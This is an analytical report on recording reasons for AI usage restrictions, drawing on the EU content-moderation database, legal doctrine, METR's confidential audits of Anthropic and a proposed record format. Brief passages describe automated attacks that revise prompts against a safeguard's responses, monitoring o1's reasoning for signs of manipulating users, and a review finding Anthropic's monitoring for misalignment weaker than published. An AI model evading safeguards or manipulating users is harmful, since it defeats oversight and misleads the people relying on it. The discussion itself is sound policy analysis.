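The European Union requires reasons on a far larger scale. Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post or suspends an account must send the user a statement of reasons. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) calls this the most developed record of individual decisions with prescribed contents. The platform must state what it has restricted, the facts it relied on, whether it used automated tools and how the user can appeal. It must also say whether the content broke the law or the platform's own terms, and explain why. Platforms then send their statements, without personal data, to a public database that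 the European Commission opened in September 2023.

A platform's choice between citing the law and citing its own terms resembles the distinction between a legal requirement and the other reasons for restricting an AI model. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) analysed 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023 and found that 99.8% cited the platform's terms and 0.2% cited illegality.

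Some of the 99.8% may also have been illegal, because platforms' terms often prohibit illegal content and a platform can apply one set of terms across Europe more easily than the laws of each country. Amazon, for example, filed breaches of German packaging law as violations of its terms. Facebook, by contrast, labelled content illegal but cited a section of its own terms as the legal ground.

The terms can also cover very different concerns. Google Shopping's most common ground was promotional text over a product image, while TikTok's grounds included hate speech. Both companies filed these as violations of their terms, so a reader who saw only that field could not tell a rule about how advertisements look from a rule meant to protect people.

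Platforms had to fill in a text field of up to 5,000 characters, which gave them room to explain more. Google Shopping used the same standard paragraph in 99.5% of its statements. TikTok wrote a single sentence in 98.5% of its statements, saying in effect that it had acted after its own investigation. Platforms left an optional field for a link to the relevant law or rule empty 99.9% of the time. AliExpress was more helpful. For example, it told one seller that the brand name on a listing was wrong, which the seller could correct. This suggests that a platform can give specific reasons even when it makes a very large number of decisions.

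### Contradictions in the database

A vague reason may still be true. To check accuracy, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, compared 353 million statements that eight social media platforms made in the database's first 100 days with the companies' own published reports on their moderation.

X, formerly Twitter, labelled all its statements as concerning illegal content, whereas nearly every other platform cited its own terms more than 99% of the time. X also said in the database that it had used no automation, but in its own report it said that 74% of its actions against accounts and 37% of its actions against content were automated. TikTok, by contrast, recorded a higher automated share in the database (95%) than in its own report (45% of content removals, excluding advertisements). The periods covered by the two sources overlapped only partly, but that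 is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Some errors were probably innocent. Snapchat attributed several hundred decisions to "trusted flaggers" before national authorities had appointed any of these outside bodies, which report illegal content. The company already ran its own programme with the same name and had apparently confused the two.

The problems persisted as platforms gained experience. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025) compares early statements with later ones and reports that Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X had increased their use of a vague category for content outside the "scope of platform service", while YouTube and Snapchat had reduced theirs. X's entries on automation and types of content had barely changed.

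The Commission introduced standard templates for the platforms' own reports in July 2025 and adjusted the database to match. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined 630 million statements from the second half of that year. They compared the reports with the database on how many actions each company said it had taken on its own initiative to enforce its terms. The totals should have been the same.

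| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the company's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |

Facebook's two totals are close, as are Pinterest's, which suggests that large companies can keep the two records roughly consistent. YouTube's two totals differ by a factor of about 176. The comparison can't show which figure is right, and matching figures could both be wrong.

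Companies also differed in how they chose between citing the law and citing their own terms. LinkedIn and Pinterest said they file content under their terms when it breaks both. Snapchat also relied on its terms, but used an extra field to mark 28.9% of its terms-based actions as also involving illegal content. X said it takes no action on its own initiative on grounds of illegality. This fits its 2023 entries only if X later changed its practice or outsiders prompted all of those earlier decisions.

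### Is the form to blame?

Companies have an incentive to choose the least demanding answer. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) also attributes the problem to the reporting tools, which let platforms meet the formal requirements with minimal or vague details.

The database asks for a category as well as a ground, and one category is "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) points out that this overlaps with the more specific categories. For example, it includes age restrictions, which also appear under the protection of minors. Almost anything a platform removes for breaking a specific rule also breaks its terms. The platform can therefore choose between two true answers, and the less informative one may be safer if a regulator later questions the decision.

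Ranucci and colleagues also used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to sort the terms of 31 online services into the database's categories. The model chose the catch-all category most often. It faced no regulatory pressure, so this may reflect a problem with the form, but the evidence is weak because a human reader agreed with only 12% of the model's catch-all labels in a small sample. The overlap in the form itself is stronger evidence. Ranucci and colleagues propose a compulsory field for the kind of rule that a platform is enforcing, such as one about harm, commerce, procedure or eligibility. This would separate Google Shopping's advertising rule from TikTok's rule on hate speech.

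Inconsistent vocabulary also makes checking harder. *From Reports to Reality* (2025) gives the example of Instagram, which refers to "account terminations" in its reports and "account restrictions" in the database. Before comparing the totals, an auditor has to find out whether the two terms cover the same actions.

The European experience applies only partly to AI restrictions. A platform may have to explain a million decisions a day, so it is bound to automate most of the writing. An AI developer has perhaps a hundred restrictions, and one person could write a specific reason for each within a few weeks. A platform's statements also explain how it applied a rule, whereas a rationale record explains why the rule exists. Even so, if a form for AI restrictions offered "safety" or "company policy" as an answer, many developers would probably choose it.

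### On file, true and read

A regulator can easily check whether a developer has recorded a reason for each restriction. Most of the platforms would pass this test, since they have filed hundreds of millions of statements. A developer could also pass it with little effort by writing respectable reasons long after making its decisions.

Finding out whether a reason is true takes more work. An auditor can compare a company's accounts with one another, as Trujillo and colleagues did. She could use Anthropic's differing accounts of Fable 5's safeguard on AI development, for example, to decide what to ask, but she would need internal evidence to find the answer. She could also check whether a company keeps a restriction when its stated reason no longer applies. If a developer restricts a use because of a high error rate and still restricts it after the errors disappear, the stated reason was probably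 incomplete.

A reason that was true when recorded can also become false. The assumption about horizontal speed was sound for Ariane 4 but not for Ariane 5. AI developers face this problem more often, because each new model can make old test results irrelevant.

Even a true reason prevents a mistake only if somebody reads it in time. The students in Rome read theirs because the experiment required it, and American regulators read drug labels and receive the reasons for nuclear limits. On Ariane 5, nobody had the task of comparing the old assumptions with the new flight path. In recommendations published by the European Space Agency, the inquiry board asked engineers to identify every implicit assumption in the flight software and check it against the limits of the equipment, and asked outside reviewers to examine "the substance of arguments, rather than check that verifications have been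 made". The equivalent for an AI developer would be to have somebody reread the reasons for its restrictions alongside each new model's test results before that model goes on sale.

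## What are the arguments against giving reasons?

Giving a reason can harm a developer even when the reason is accurate. An attacker might learn something from it, or a lawyer might quote it in court. Most of these risks arise when the developer publishes the reason, so they are weaker arguments against writing it down for its own staff.

### Reasons commit the people who give them

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in "Giving Reasons" (1995) that a reason is more general than the decision it supports. If a teacher accepts a late essay "because he was ill", she tells the class what to expect the next time a pupil is ill. If she accepts it without comment, she makes no promise about later cases. People who give a reason therefore commit themselves, at least provisionally, to deciding later cases it covers in the same way, including cases they haven't thought about.

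This helps to explain why legal decision-makers often don't give reasons. Juries don't explain their verdicts, and the US Supreme Court usually gives no reason for declining to hear a case. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, note that many judicial decisions come without detailed reasons, or without any.

A developer that must act quickly has good cause to worry that giving a reason will commit it to a general rule. Suppose a tester reports that a model gives useful advice on growing a dangerous microbe, and within hours the developer blocks questions about that whole family of microbes. If the developer says it blocks every topic on which the model could help someone grow a dangerous organism, customers may ask why it still answers questions about other families. If it gives a narrower reason, it may later find that it misunderstood the danger. Schauer argued in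 later work that a judge who makes a general rule while deciding one dispute can be misled by that dispute, which may be less typical than it seems. A developer reacting to one alarming report is in much the same position.

However, the commitment is only provisional, and a reason need not amount to a complete rule. In *Setting precedents without making norms?*, Stevens (2020) argues that judges should state their reasons but need not always turn them into a definite general norm. A judge may be confident that her decision is right without being sure she can write a good rule for later cases.

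In *Dillon v. Legg* (1968), for example, California's Supreme Court let a mother sue over the shock of seeing a car kill her daughter. The court listed relevant considerations, such as how near the mother had been and how closely she was related to the victim, but set no fixed test. Burke, a dissenting judge, complained that this left the law unpredictable. Twenty-one years later, after many more cases, the court turned the considerations into firm requirements.

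The developer could similarly write on the Friday night, "One tester got worrying answers. We don't know how far the problem extends, and we will review this block within 30 days." That would commit it to a review but not to a theory of what makes a microbe dangerous. Anthropic took this approach in 2025 when it called its stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 provisional.

Burke's complaint still has some force. A provisional reason is less useful to deployers for planning, because much of a reason's value to them lies in the commitment that worries the developer. A developer that wants to avoid commitment can give "safety" as its reason. In principle this would oblige it to block everything unsafe, but in practice it doesn't settle any case. The need to act quickly can excuse a vague reason during a restriction's first few weeks, but hardly for two years.

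### Could a reason help an attacker?

If a developer says it blocked a topic because its model is unusually capable in that area, attackers learn which model to target. A detailed reason may also reveal what a safeguard detects, which would help attackers test ways around it. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes automated attacks that repeatedly revise a prompt, using the safeguard's response to each version as feedback.

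In those attacks, though, the feedback comes from the block itself, so the attacker would get it even if the developer gave no reason. He learns little from a notice that a classifier has flagged his request as "biology", since he knows what he asked. If the developer also hides the block, as Anthropic first did with one Fable 5 safeguard, users can't report mistaken blocks because they can't see them.

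Security engineers have long distrusted secrecy as a defence. A good cipher stays secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key. A classifier has no key, and nobody can prove that it will resist attack. A developer therefore gains some protection by hiding the details of how the classifier works, but much less by hiding the general reason for having it.

In one case, in December 2026, publishing the full reason would have been very dangerous. On 2 December, three US government bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), warned that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that the warning referred to the two companies' findings. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics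 behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

The companies have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A complete record of the reasons for that last restriction would contain the attacks themselves. Other researchers, including hostile ones, would know where to look if they learned even the name of an affected algorithm, and the companies did not give one.

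The companies still disclosed enough for most people to act on. The reason is plainly a demonstrated hazard. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so patching one faulty program won't remove them. The companies urge everyone to move to the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, which rely on different mathematics and aren't affected. An engineer at a bank can follow this advice without knowing what the flaw is. She can also tell how seriously the companies take it, because they have brought their own move forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

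Anthropic had published much more in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and another on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The difference suggests that Anthropic decides how much to publish based on who the details would put at risk. If so, the December secrecy should end once most systems have moved to the new standards, but the companies have not stated any condition for ending it.

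Withholding the evidence has also caused problems. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the three government bodies found no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate NSA notice on the same day called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Outsiders can't tell which description is better. Bitcoin owners don't know whether the mathematics that authorises their payments is affected, and the companies could hardly tell them without thieves finding out as well.

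The secrecy may not last long, either. Two companies made such discoveries separately, and they acknowledge that non-American laboratories are also doing this research. Withholding the details probably gives defenders some time, but how much this helps depends on how many of them use it.

The security objection is a strong argument against publishing evidence about a few serious hazards. It is a weak argument against naming the type of reason, and it doesn't apply to explaining restrictions that have nothing to do with attackers, such as OpenAI's ban on gambling.

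### Written reasons as evidence in court

A cautious lawyer might advise a developer never to write "the model misreads drug doses", because an injured patient's lawyer could read the sentence to a jury. American courts generally allow a company's own statements as evidence against it, and each side in a lawsuit can demand the other's relevant internal documents. This objection, unlike the security one, therefore applies even to a record meant only for the developer's staff.

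A record that names a weakness, the evidence for it and the person responsible would be useful to anyone suing the developer. In 1981 a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages against Ford over the fuel tank of its Pinto car. The evidence included Ford's own crash tests and its knowledge of cheap ways to make the tank safer. Keeping such a record might even leave a careful developer worse off than a rival that never tested for the weakness.

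But under American product liability law, a manufacturer may also have to pay because it failed to warn customers of a foreseeable risk. A warning that explains what can go wrong is likely to protect the manufacturer better than a bare prohibition. A pharmacist who reads "Not for medical use" won't learn that the model confuses milligrams with micrograms, but the sentence that alarmed the lawyer comes much closer to explaining this.

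How a company acts on what it knows also matters. Ford's tests were so damaging because Ford sold the car without changing the tank. A developer that finds a weakness and restricts the use can use the record to show that it took the danger seriously. If it does nothing, the record will hurt it, and most people would probably consider that fair.

It is still unclear how far US product liability law covers AI models. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability and failure-to-warn claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her teenage son's suicide. The ruling was preliminary and did not decide whether the company was at fault. The European Union has gone further with a new product liability directive, which explicitly covers software, including AI, and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Courts can order a company to disclose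 relevant evidence, and if it doesn't, they must presume the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. This discourages developers from hiding records more than it discourages them from failing to keep any.

In the United States, a federal rule of evidence stops an injured person from proving negligence by showing that a company made its product safer after the accident, since companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. Several courts have held that the rule doesn't protect a company's own analysis of what went wrong. If a developer adds a restriction after an incident, the rule may therefore stop an injured person from using the restriction to prove negligence, but not from using the document that explains it.

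The risk that its records will be used in lawsuits gives a developer a real reason to keep them vague, and only legislators can fully remove that risk. US law bars people from using the reports of federal air accident investigators in lawsuits for damages, which lets the investigators write frankly. A similar rule for AI would need limits, or a developer could shield any embarrassing fact by putting it in the protected record.

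### Mixed and invented reasons

A committee that restricts a model might include an engineer who worries about errors and a sales manager who wants to protect a more expensive product. If both vote for the restriction, it may have no single reason, and whoever fills in the record will probably write down the engineer's reason.

She may not even be lying, because people are often wrong about their own motives. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right, but none mentioned its position when asked why.

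A false reason can do more harm than a missing one. An auditor who finds no reason recorded knows that she has to investigate, but she may not look further if she finds a plausible one. A legal duty to give reasons does not guarantee that they are accurate, as the contradictory entries in the EU's moderation database show.

Some developers have nevertheless admitted to mixed motives. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. OpenAI hid the raw reasoning and showed users a summary instead. In its announcement, it gave several reasons, including user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning for problems such as signs that the model was manipulating a user.

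OpenAI thought that monitoring would work only if the model could express its thoughts freely, so it did not want to train the model to make its reasoning comply with company policy. But it also did not want to show users reasoning that might break that policy, so it hid the reasoning. This argument is plausible, and a company that wanted to look good could have published it alone. OpenAI also mentioned competition, which gave readers a reason to expect that it would keep the reasoning hidden even if somebody solved the monitoring problem.

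OpenAI did not explain how much weight it gave each factor or whether any one of them would have been enough. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a rival model whose reasoning users could read, and within weeks OpenAI began to show more detailed summaries. The argument about monitoring had not changed, so OpenAI was probably responding to user demand and competition. An outsider could infer this because OpenAI had listed its reasons separately.

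In *A Theory of Judicial Candor*, Fallon distinguishes two duties of candor. The narrow one requires judges not to knowingly mislead, and the broader one also requires them to disclose weaknesses in their reasoning and the motives that may have influenced it. A developer can reasonably accept the narrow duty for every restriction. The broader duty would be hard to enforce, since even an honest committee may not know why its members voted as they did.

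American courts partly solve this problem by holding government agencies to the reasons they gave when they acted. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped the managers of a utility company from benefiting fully from shares they bought during its reorganisation. The commission based its order on earlier court decisions about managers' duties, but the Supreme Court found that those decisions did not support it. The commission then tried to defend the order by citing its own experience of such reorganisations. The Court refused to consider this ground because the commission had not relied on it when it made the order.

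Under the rule, an agency can still think of a better reason and decide again. The commission did that, reached the same result, and won in the Supreme Court in 1947. But it had to adopt the new reason itself, and could not leave its lawyers to supply one in court.

Records from the time of a decision can also expose an invented reason. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census. The department claimed that the answers were needed to enforce voting rights law, but the evidence showed that the Commerce Secretary had decided to add the question well before anyone asked him to for that purpose.

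*Chenery* does not bind private companies, but an auditor could borrow its method. She could ask for the reason the developer wrote down when it imposed the restriction, and treat any reason added later as a new one that needs its own evidence. For example, OpenAI's safety argument against training rival models appeared in its usage policy long after the ban did. The argument may still be right, but it is poor evidence of why OpenAI adopted the ban.

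### Do customers need reasons at all?

If a head chef tells a new waiter not to recommend the oysters, the waiter will probably just do as she asks. He assumes that she has a reason and that it's none of his business.

Anthropic asks Claude to take a similar attitude. The constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026 sets out how the company wants the model to behave. In it, Anthropic tells Claude to generally follow a business's restrictive or unusual instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them, even an unstated one. For example, a bank might tell a customer service assistant built on Claude never to discuss exchange rates. Claude doesn't need to know whether the bank fears complaints about bad forecasts or wants customers to call its currency desk. Perhaps Anthropic's customers can likewise trust that the company has legitimate reasons for its restrictions,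 even when it doesn't state them.

Claude's trust in the bank is fair because it has limits. This kind of restriction makes Claude do less, so it does little harm if the bank's reason is poor. Under the constitution, the more harmful a business's instructions could be, the less benefit of the doubt it gets. Claude should also tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so they can look for help elsewhere. And the business has agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, which makes it responsible for using Claude properly.

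A company that builds on a developer's model has more at stake than the waiter, who loses nothing if the chef is wrong about the oysters. A start-up that abandons a product because it misunderstood a clause loses its investment. The developer may also sell a competing product, which makes it harder to assume that its motives are innocent.

The company also has to apply the restriction to cases that the developer didn't mention. If a chef tells a waiter to stop serving oysters, a diner may ask him about the mussels instead. If the oysters came in a bad delivery, the mussels that arrived with them may be bad too, but if the kitchen is only running low on oysters, the mussels are fine. The waiter can follow the chef's instruction without knowing her reason, but he needs the reason to answer the diner.

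Anthropic evidently agrees that rules alone are not enough in such cases. Its constitution replaced an earlier list of standalone principles, and much of the new text explains why Anthropic wants Claude to behave in certain ways. Anthropic hopes these explanations will help Claude use good judgement in situations that no rule covers. A hospital software company similarly needs an explanation to decide whether rewriting a discharge letter counts as medical advice.

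Customers can still sensibly trust a developer without being given reasons when a restriction is clear and cheap to obey and they can easily go elsewhere. A developer that expects the same trust for an expensive or ambiguous restriction is asking for more trust than its own model gives a bank.

### Full reasons for auditors and a summary for the public

A developer could try to meet several of these objections at once by showing its full reasons to auditors in confidence and publishing a summary. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic defends this arrangement for safety information in general. It says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it gives outside evaluators deep access and lets them share evidence and conclusions. Six employees of the evaluator METR received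 equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), while Anthropic kept the power to require some redactions.

METR's work is a good test of how much the public learns from an auditor who has seen more than they have, though METR has examined the risks of Anthropic's models and not the company's usage restrictions.

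Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against the company's intentions. Their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Confidential access worked well here because the public learned that the published evidence was too favourable.

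METR's second piece of work was much more thorough. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

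Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was allowed to reveal that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Disclosing redactions this way is far better than leaving them unmarked. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

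METR quotes Anthropic as saying that it made the redactions to withhold confidential details that might help other companies develop AI faster. That reason mixes safety and competition, as do its reasons for limiting Fable 5's help with AI development. The public can't tell which concern led to which redaction without help from METR or a similar organization.

A summary can also be more reassuring than the document behind it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the overall speedup exceeded two. METR calculated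 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public sentence matched the central estimate but left out the uncertainty, which mattered because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by then. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

METR has more than once criticised a company it depends on for access, although such dependence might make an auditor hesitate. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. Audits can also be published without heavy redaction. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026),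 and METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, they had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should nevertheless publish as much of their evidence as they can. She accepts that outsiders have to trust an evaluator not to lie, but argues that they shouldn't also have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators published only verdicts, nobody could easily tell a rigorous evaluator from one that was too friendly to the company. She concedes that limited time and companies' trade secrets make complete transparency impossible.

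Cotra also doubts that there is much for auditors to verify yet, because companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or disprove. The same problem would arise with restrictions. If the record for a restriction contained only the words "safety concerns", an auditor would have nothing to check, even with permission to read all of the developer's files.

Confidential review also takes a lot of work. METR's November assessment took the equivalent of one person working for about half a year, and it covered a single subject. No auditor will spend that long on each of a hundred clauses in a usage policy. The arrangement makes most sense for the few restrictions whose evidence would be dangerous to publish, such as those on biological weapons or cryptography. A developer that bans political campaigning or reselling access would have little evidence to protect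 and could publish its reason.

The arrangement would also give deployers too little information. A start-up such as the one with the diabetes app would see only the public summary, which would be of little use unless it included the type of reason and the lifting condition.

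## What would a useful record of a restriction contain?

A record of the reasons for one restriction could fit on a page. No law or standard prescribes its contents. The nine fields below are a proposal that combines practices from software, information security and the older industries that record reasons for their limits.

### Records that other people already keep

Software teams often lose track of why an earlier team built something the way it did. Michael Nygard proposed architecture decision records to address this in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011). He pointed out that a newcomer who finds an unexplained decision can only accept or change it blindly. If circumstances have changed, the decision may no longer be right, and a team that accepts too many decisions blindly becomes afraid to change anything. But changing a decision can cause problems if it served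 a purpose that nobody has tested for yet.

Each of Nygard's records covers one decision in a page or two, under five headings: title, context, decision, status and consequences. The context section describes the pressures on the team, including political ones, in neutral language and points out where they conflict. The consequences section includes unwelcome effects. If the team later reverses the decision, it keeps the record and marks it "superseded". When Nygard wrote, between six and ten developers had worked on projects with such records, and all of them valued the context. But his company had used the format for little more than three months and was judging its own idea. According to *Architecture Decision Record*, an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, a single page is usually enough, and short decision records are worth considering outside software too.

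Nygard's format has no field for the type of reason, but information security managers do use one. To be certified under ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, a company must write a Statement of Applicability listing its controls, which are safeguards such as staff screening or protection against malware. High Table's *How to write an ISO 27001 Statement of Applicability* explains that the company must justify each control it includes, state whether it is in place, and justify leaving out any control in the standard's annex. ISO/IEC 42001, the equivalent standard for managing AI, has the same requirement, according to ISO 42001 Consultant, and SAP has published its statement. These controls are general measures, so a developer could justify all of them without explaining why it bans gambling.

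Many companies classify their justifications as legal, contractual, business or risk-based. High Table's template *Statement of Applicability* (2021) has a yes/no column for each. Two real statements show how much meaning these labels can lose in practice.

The security company Sophos lists all four kinds in the legend of its *Statement of Applicability* but uses only two. It marks six of the 93 controls as legal requirements and the other 87, including protection against malware, as "Business Requirements". One of the 87 is a control on outsourced development, which Sophos excludes because it doesn't outsource development.

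Microlise's *Statement of Applicability* is more varied. The company, which makes transport software, bases ten physical security controls on its risk assessment alone and gives combined reasons for 16 others. But it attributes both its privacy control and its control on complying with legal requirements to business requirements or best practice. Sophos cites the law for its privacy control.

The record therefore needs to give a specific reason, not just a label. According to SimpleRisk's *Control applicability and the Statement of Applicability*, auditors reject "we included it because it's in the framework" as a circular justification for a control. They want a named reason, such as a particular regulation or the result of a risk assessment. An AI developer would make the same mistake by writing that it restricts a use because its usage policy prohibits that use.

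The four kinds of reason are also too broad for AI restrictions. "Risk" would cover capability weakness, precaution and demonstrated hazard, though a deployer would respond to each quite differently, and an ethical commitment would probably be classed as "business". Still, the security practice shows that companies can record commercial reasons without embarrassment. DEWR, Australia's employment department, even accepts marketing as a reason for adding a control in its guidance.

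### The nine fields

| Field | Why it is there | Existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Exact restriction and scope | A deployer can tell whether its own product counts | Drug labels name the patients and conditions that a limit covers |
| Reason type or types | Deployers and auditors can choose a suitable response | Statements of Applicability; headings on drug labels |
| Evidence | An auditor can check it and judge its strength | Nuclear plants cite an accident analysis or admit to engineering judgement |
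| Date and status | A reader can tell an original reason from a later one | Architecture decision records |
| Owner | Somebody has to answer questions and keep the entry accurate | Members of Congress asked who would decide when to end the Fable 5 export order |
| Who may grant exemptions | A customer knows whom to ask, and whether asking is pointless | Anthropic's vetted-access programmes |
| Lifting condition | The restriction can end when its reasons do | Anthropic's 2025 announcement of stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 |
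| Review date | Somebody checks whether the facts have changed | The Ariane 5 inquiry wanted engineers to recheck old assumptions |
| Who may read the entry | Dangerous or private evidence stays confidential | The US nuclear regulator publishes reasons for limits, while plants keep security plans secret |

A useful record would contain both a condition for lifting the restriction and a review date, because the condition can be met without anyone at the developer noticing. For example, a country may repeal the law that prompted a restriction, and the restriction could stay in place. A review date requires the restriction's owner to check whether the condition has been met.

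Unlike lifting the restriction, an exemption changes the rule for only one customer. The record should name a post rather than a person as the restriction's owner, since people leave. When the developer changes its reason for the restriction, it should keep the old entry and mark it superseded, as Nygard recommended. An auditor could then see, for example, that the developer added a safety argument two years after imposing the restriction.

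Nygard's heading for consequences would make a useful tenth field in records of restrictions that burden customers. A developer could use it to record how many harmless requests a classifier blocks.

### When a restriction has several reasons

High Table's template lets a company answer "yes" to several reasons for the same control, and Microlise combines its codes. Neither method shows whether each reason would be enough by itself to justify the restriction. Anthropic also left this unclear when it gave both a safety reason and a contractual one for limiting Fable 5's help with AI development.

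A developer can close this gap by listing each set of reasons that would be enough on its own to justify the restriction. The restriction stands as long as every reason in at least one set still holds.

Suppose the maker of the invented transcription model ruled out emergency call centres for three reasons: the law requires a certification the model lacks, the model makes too many mistakes on noisy calls, and the company can't guarantee that its servers will stay up. The law alone is enough to rule out the use. The company thinks a call centre could cope with either of the other two problems on its own. Staff could correct poor transcripts as they listened, or take notes during an outage, but the company doesn't want them to have to do both. The sets are therefore {law} and {capability weakness, no uptime guarantee}.

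| What changes | {law} | {capability weakness, no uptime guarantee} | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Holds | Holds | The restriction stands |
| The model improves | Holds | Fails | It stands because of the law |
| Parliament repeals the law | Fails | Holds | It stands because of the other two reasons together |
| Both | Fails | Fails | The company has no recorded reason to keep it |

In the last row the company still can't guarantee uptime, but it had decided in advance that this reason was too weak by itself.

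In symbols, let *L* mean that the law applies, *W* that the model is too weak and *U* that there is no uptime guarantee. The restriction stands when

*L* or (*W* and *U*)

and the company can lift it when the opposite is true:

not *L*, and (not *W* or not *U*).

The sets thus determine the condition for lifting the restriction. The law must no longer apply, and the company must have either improved the model or guaranteed the service.

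A plain list of reasons would leave much more room for error. Each of the three reasons either holds or doesn't, which gives eight combinations. With the sets above, the restriction stands in five of them: the four in which the law applies and the one in which only the other two reasons hold. If the company had written only "law, accuracy, uptime", a reader who took each reason to be enough on its own would keep the restriction in seven cases. Someone who thought all three were necessary would keep it in only one, and would let emergency centres use the model as soon as its accuracy improved, even if the law still forbade it.

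To find the sets, the decision-makers can ask of each reason, "If this were the only one left, would we keep the restriction?" They then ask the same about each pair of reasons that weren't enough alone. With three reasons there are at most six questions, which is manageable in a meeting. They may misjudge their own motives, but if every set fails and the company still wants the restriction, it had a reason it didn't record.

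The method treats each reason as true or false, but accuracy comes in degrees. The company therefore has to choose a threshold, and should do so before it sees the test results. The reasons that apply can also vary by location. The law may not cover a call centre abroad, so only the second set would matter there.

When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026, the export control order was enough by itself to explain why foreign customers lost access. Americans lost access because of the order combined with the lack of a nationality check, and neither would have been enough alone.

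### Reasons given at the moment of refusal

Most users will never look up a record. They learn about a restriction when a request fails, and some developers automatically give a short reason when that happens.

When a classifier stops a Claude model, Anthropic returns a category, such as "cyber", and a plain-English explanation, such as "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." Software can act on the category, but Anthropic warns customers that the explanation's wording may change, so they should show it to people and not build programs that depend on it.

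The last of the five categories, "general_harms", covers parts of the usage policy outside the other four. If a refusal fits no category, both fields contain "null", meaning they are empty. Anthropic calls this "a normal, permanent value", so customers should not expect a reason to appear there later. An empty field is better than a wrong category, but it leaves an auditor without a stated reason to test.

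The "cyber" code covers both dangerous requests and the probably harmless ones that Anthropic blocks as a safety margin, as it also does in biology. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A programmer whose request falls within the margin might only need a better classifier, while one who wants a working exploit would need an exemption.

Some refusals have no such code. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes classifier blocks from two other kinds of refusal. Requests that fail a format or copyright check produce an ordinary 400-range error, and when the model itself declines, the customer receives normal text.

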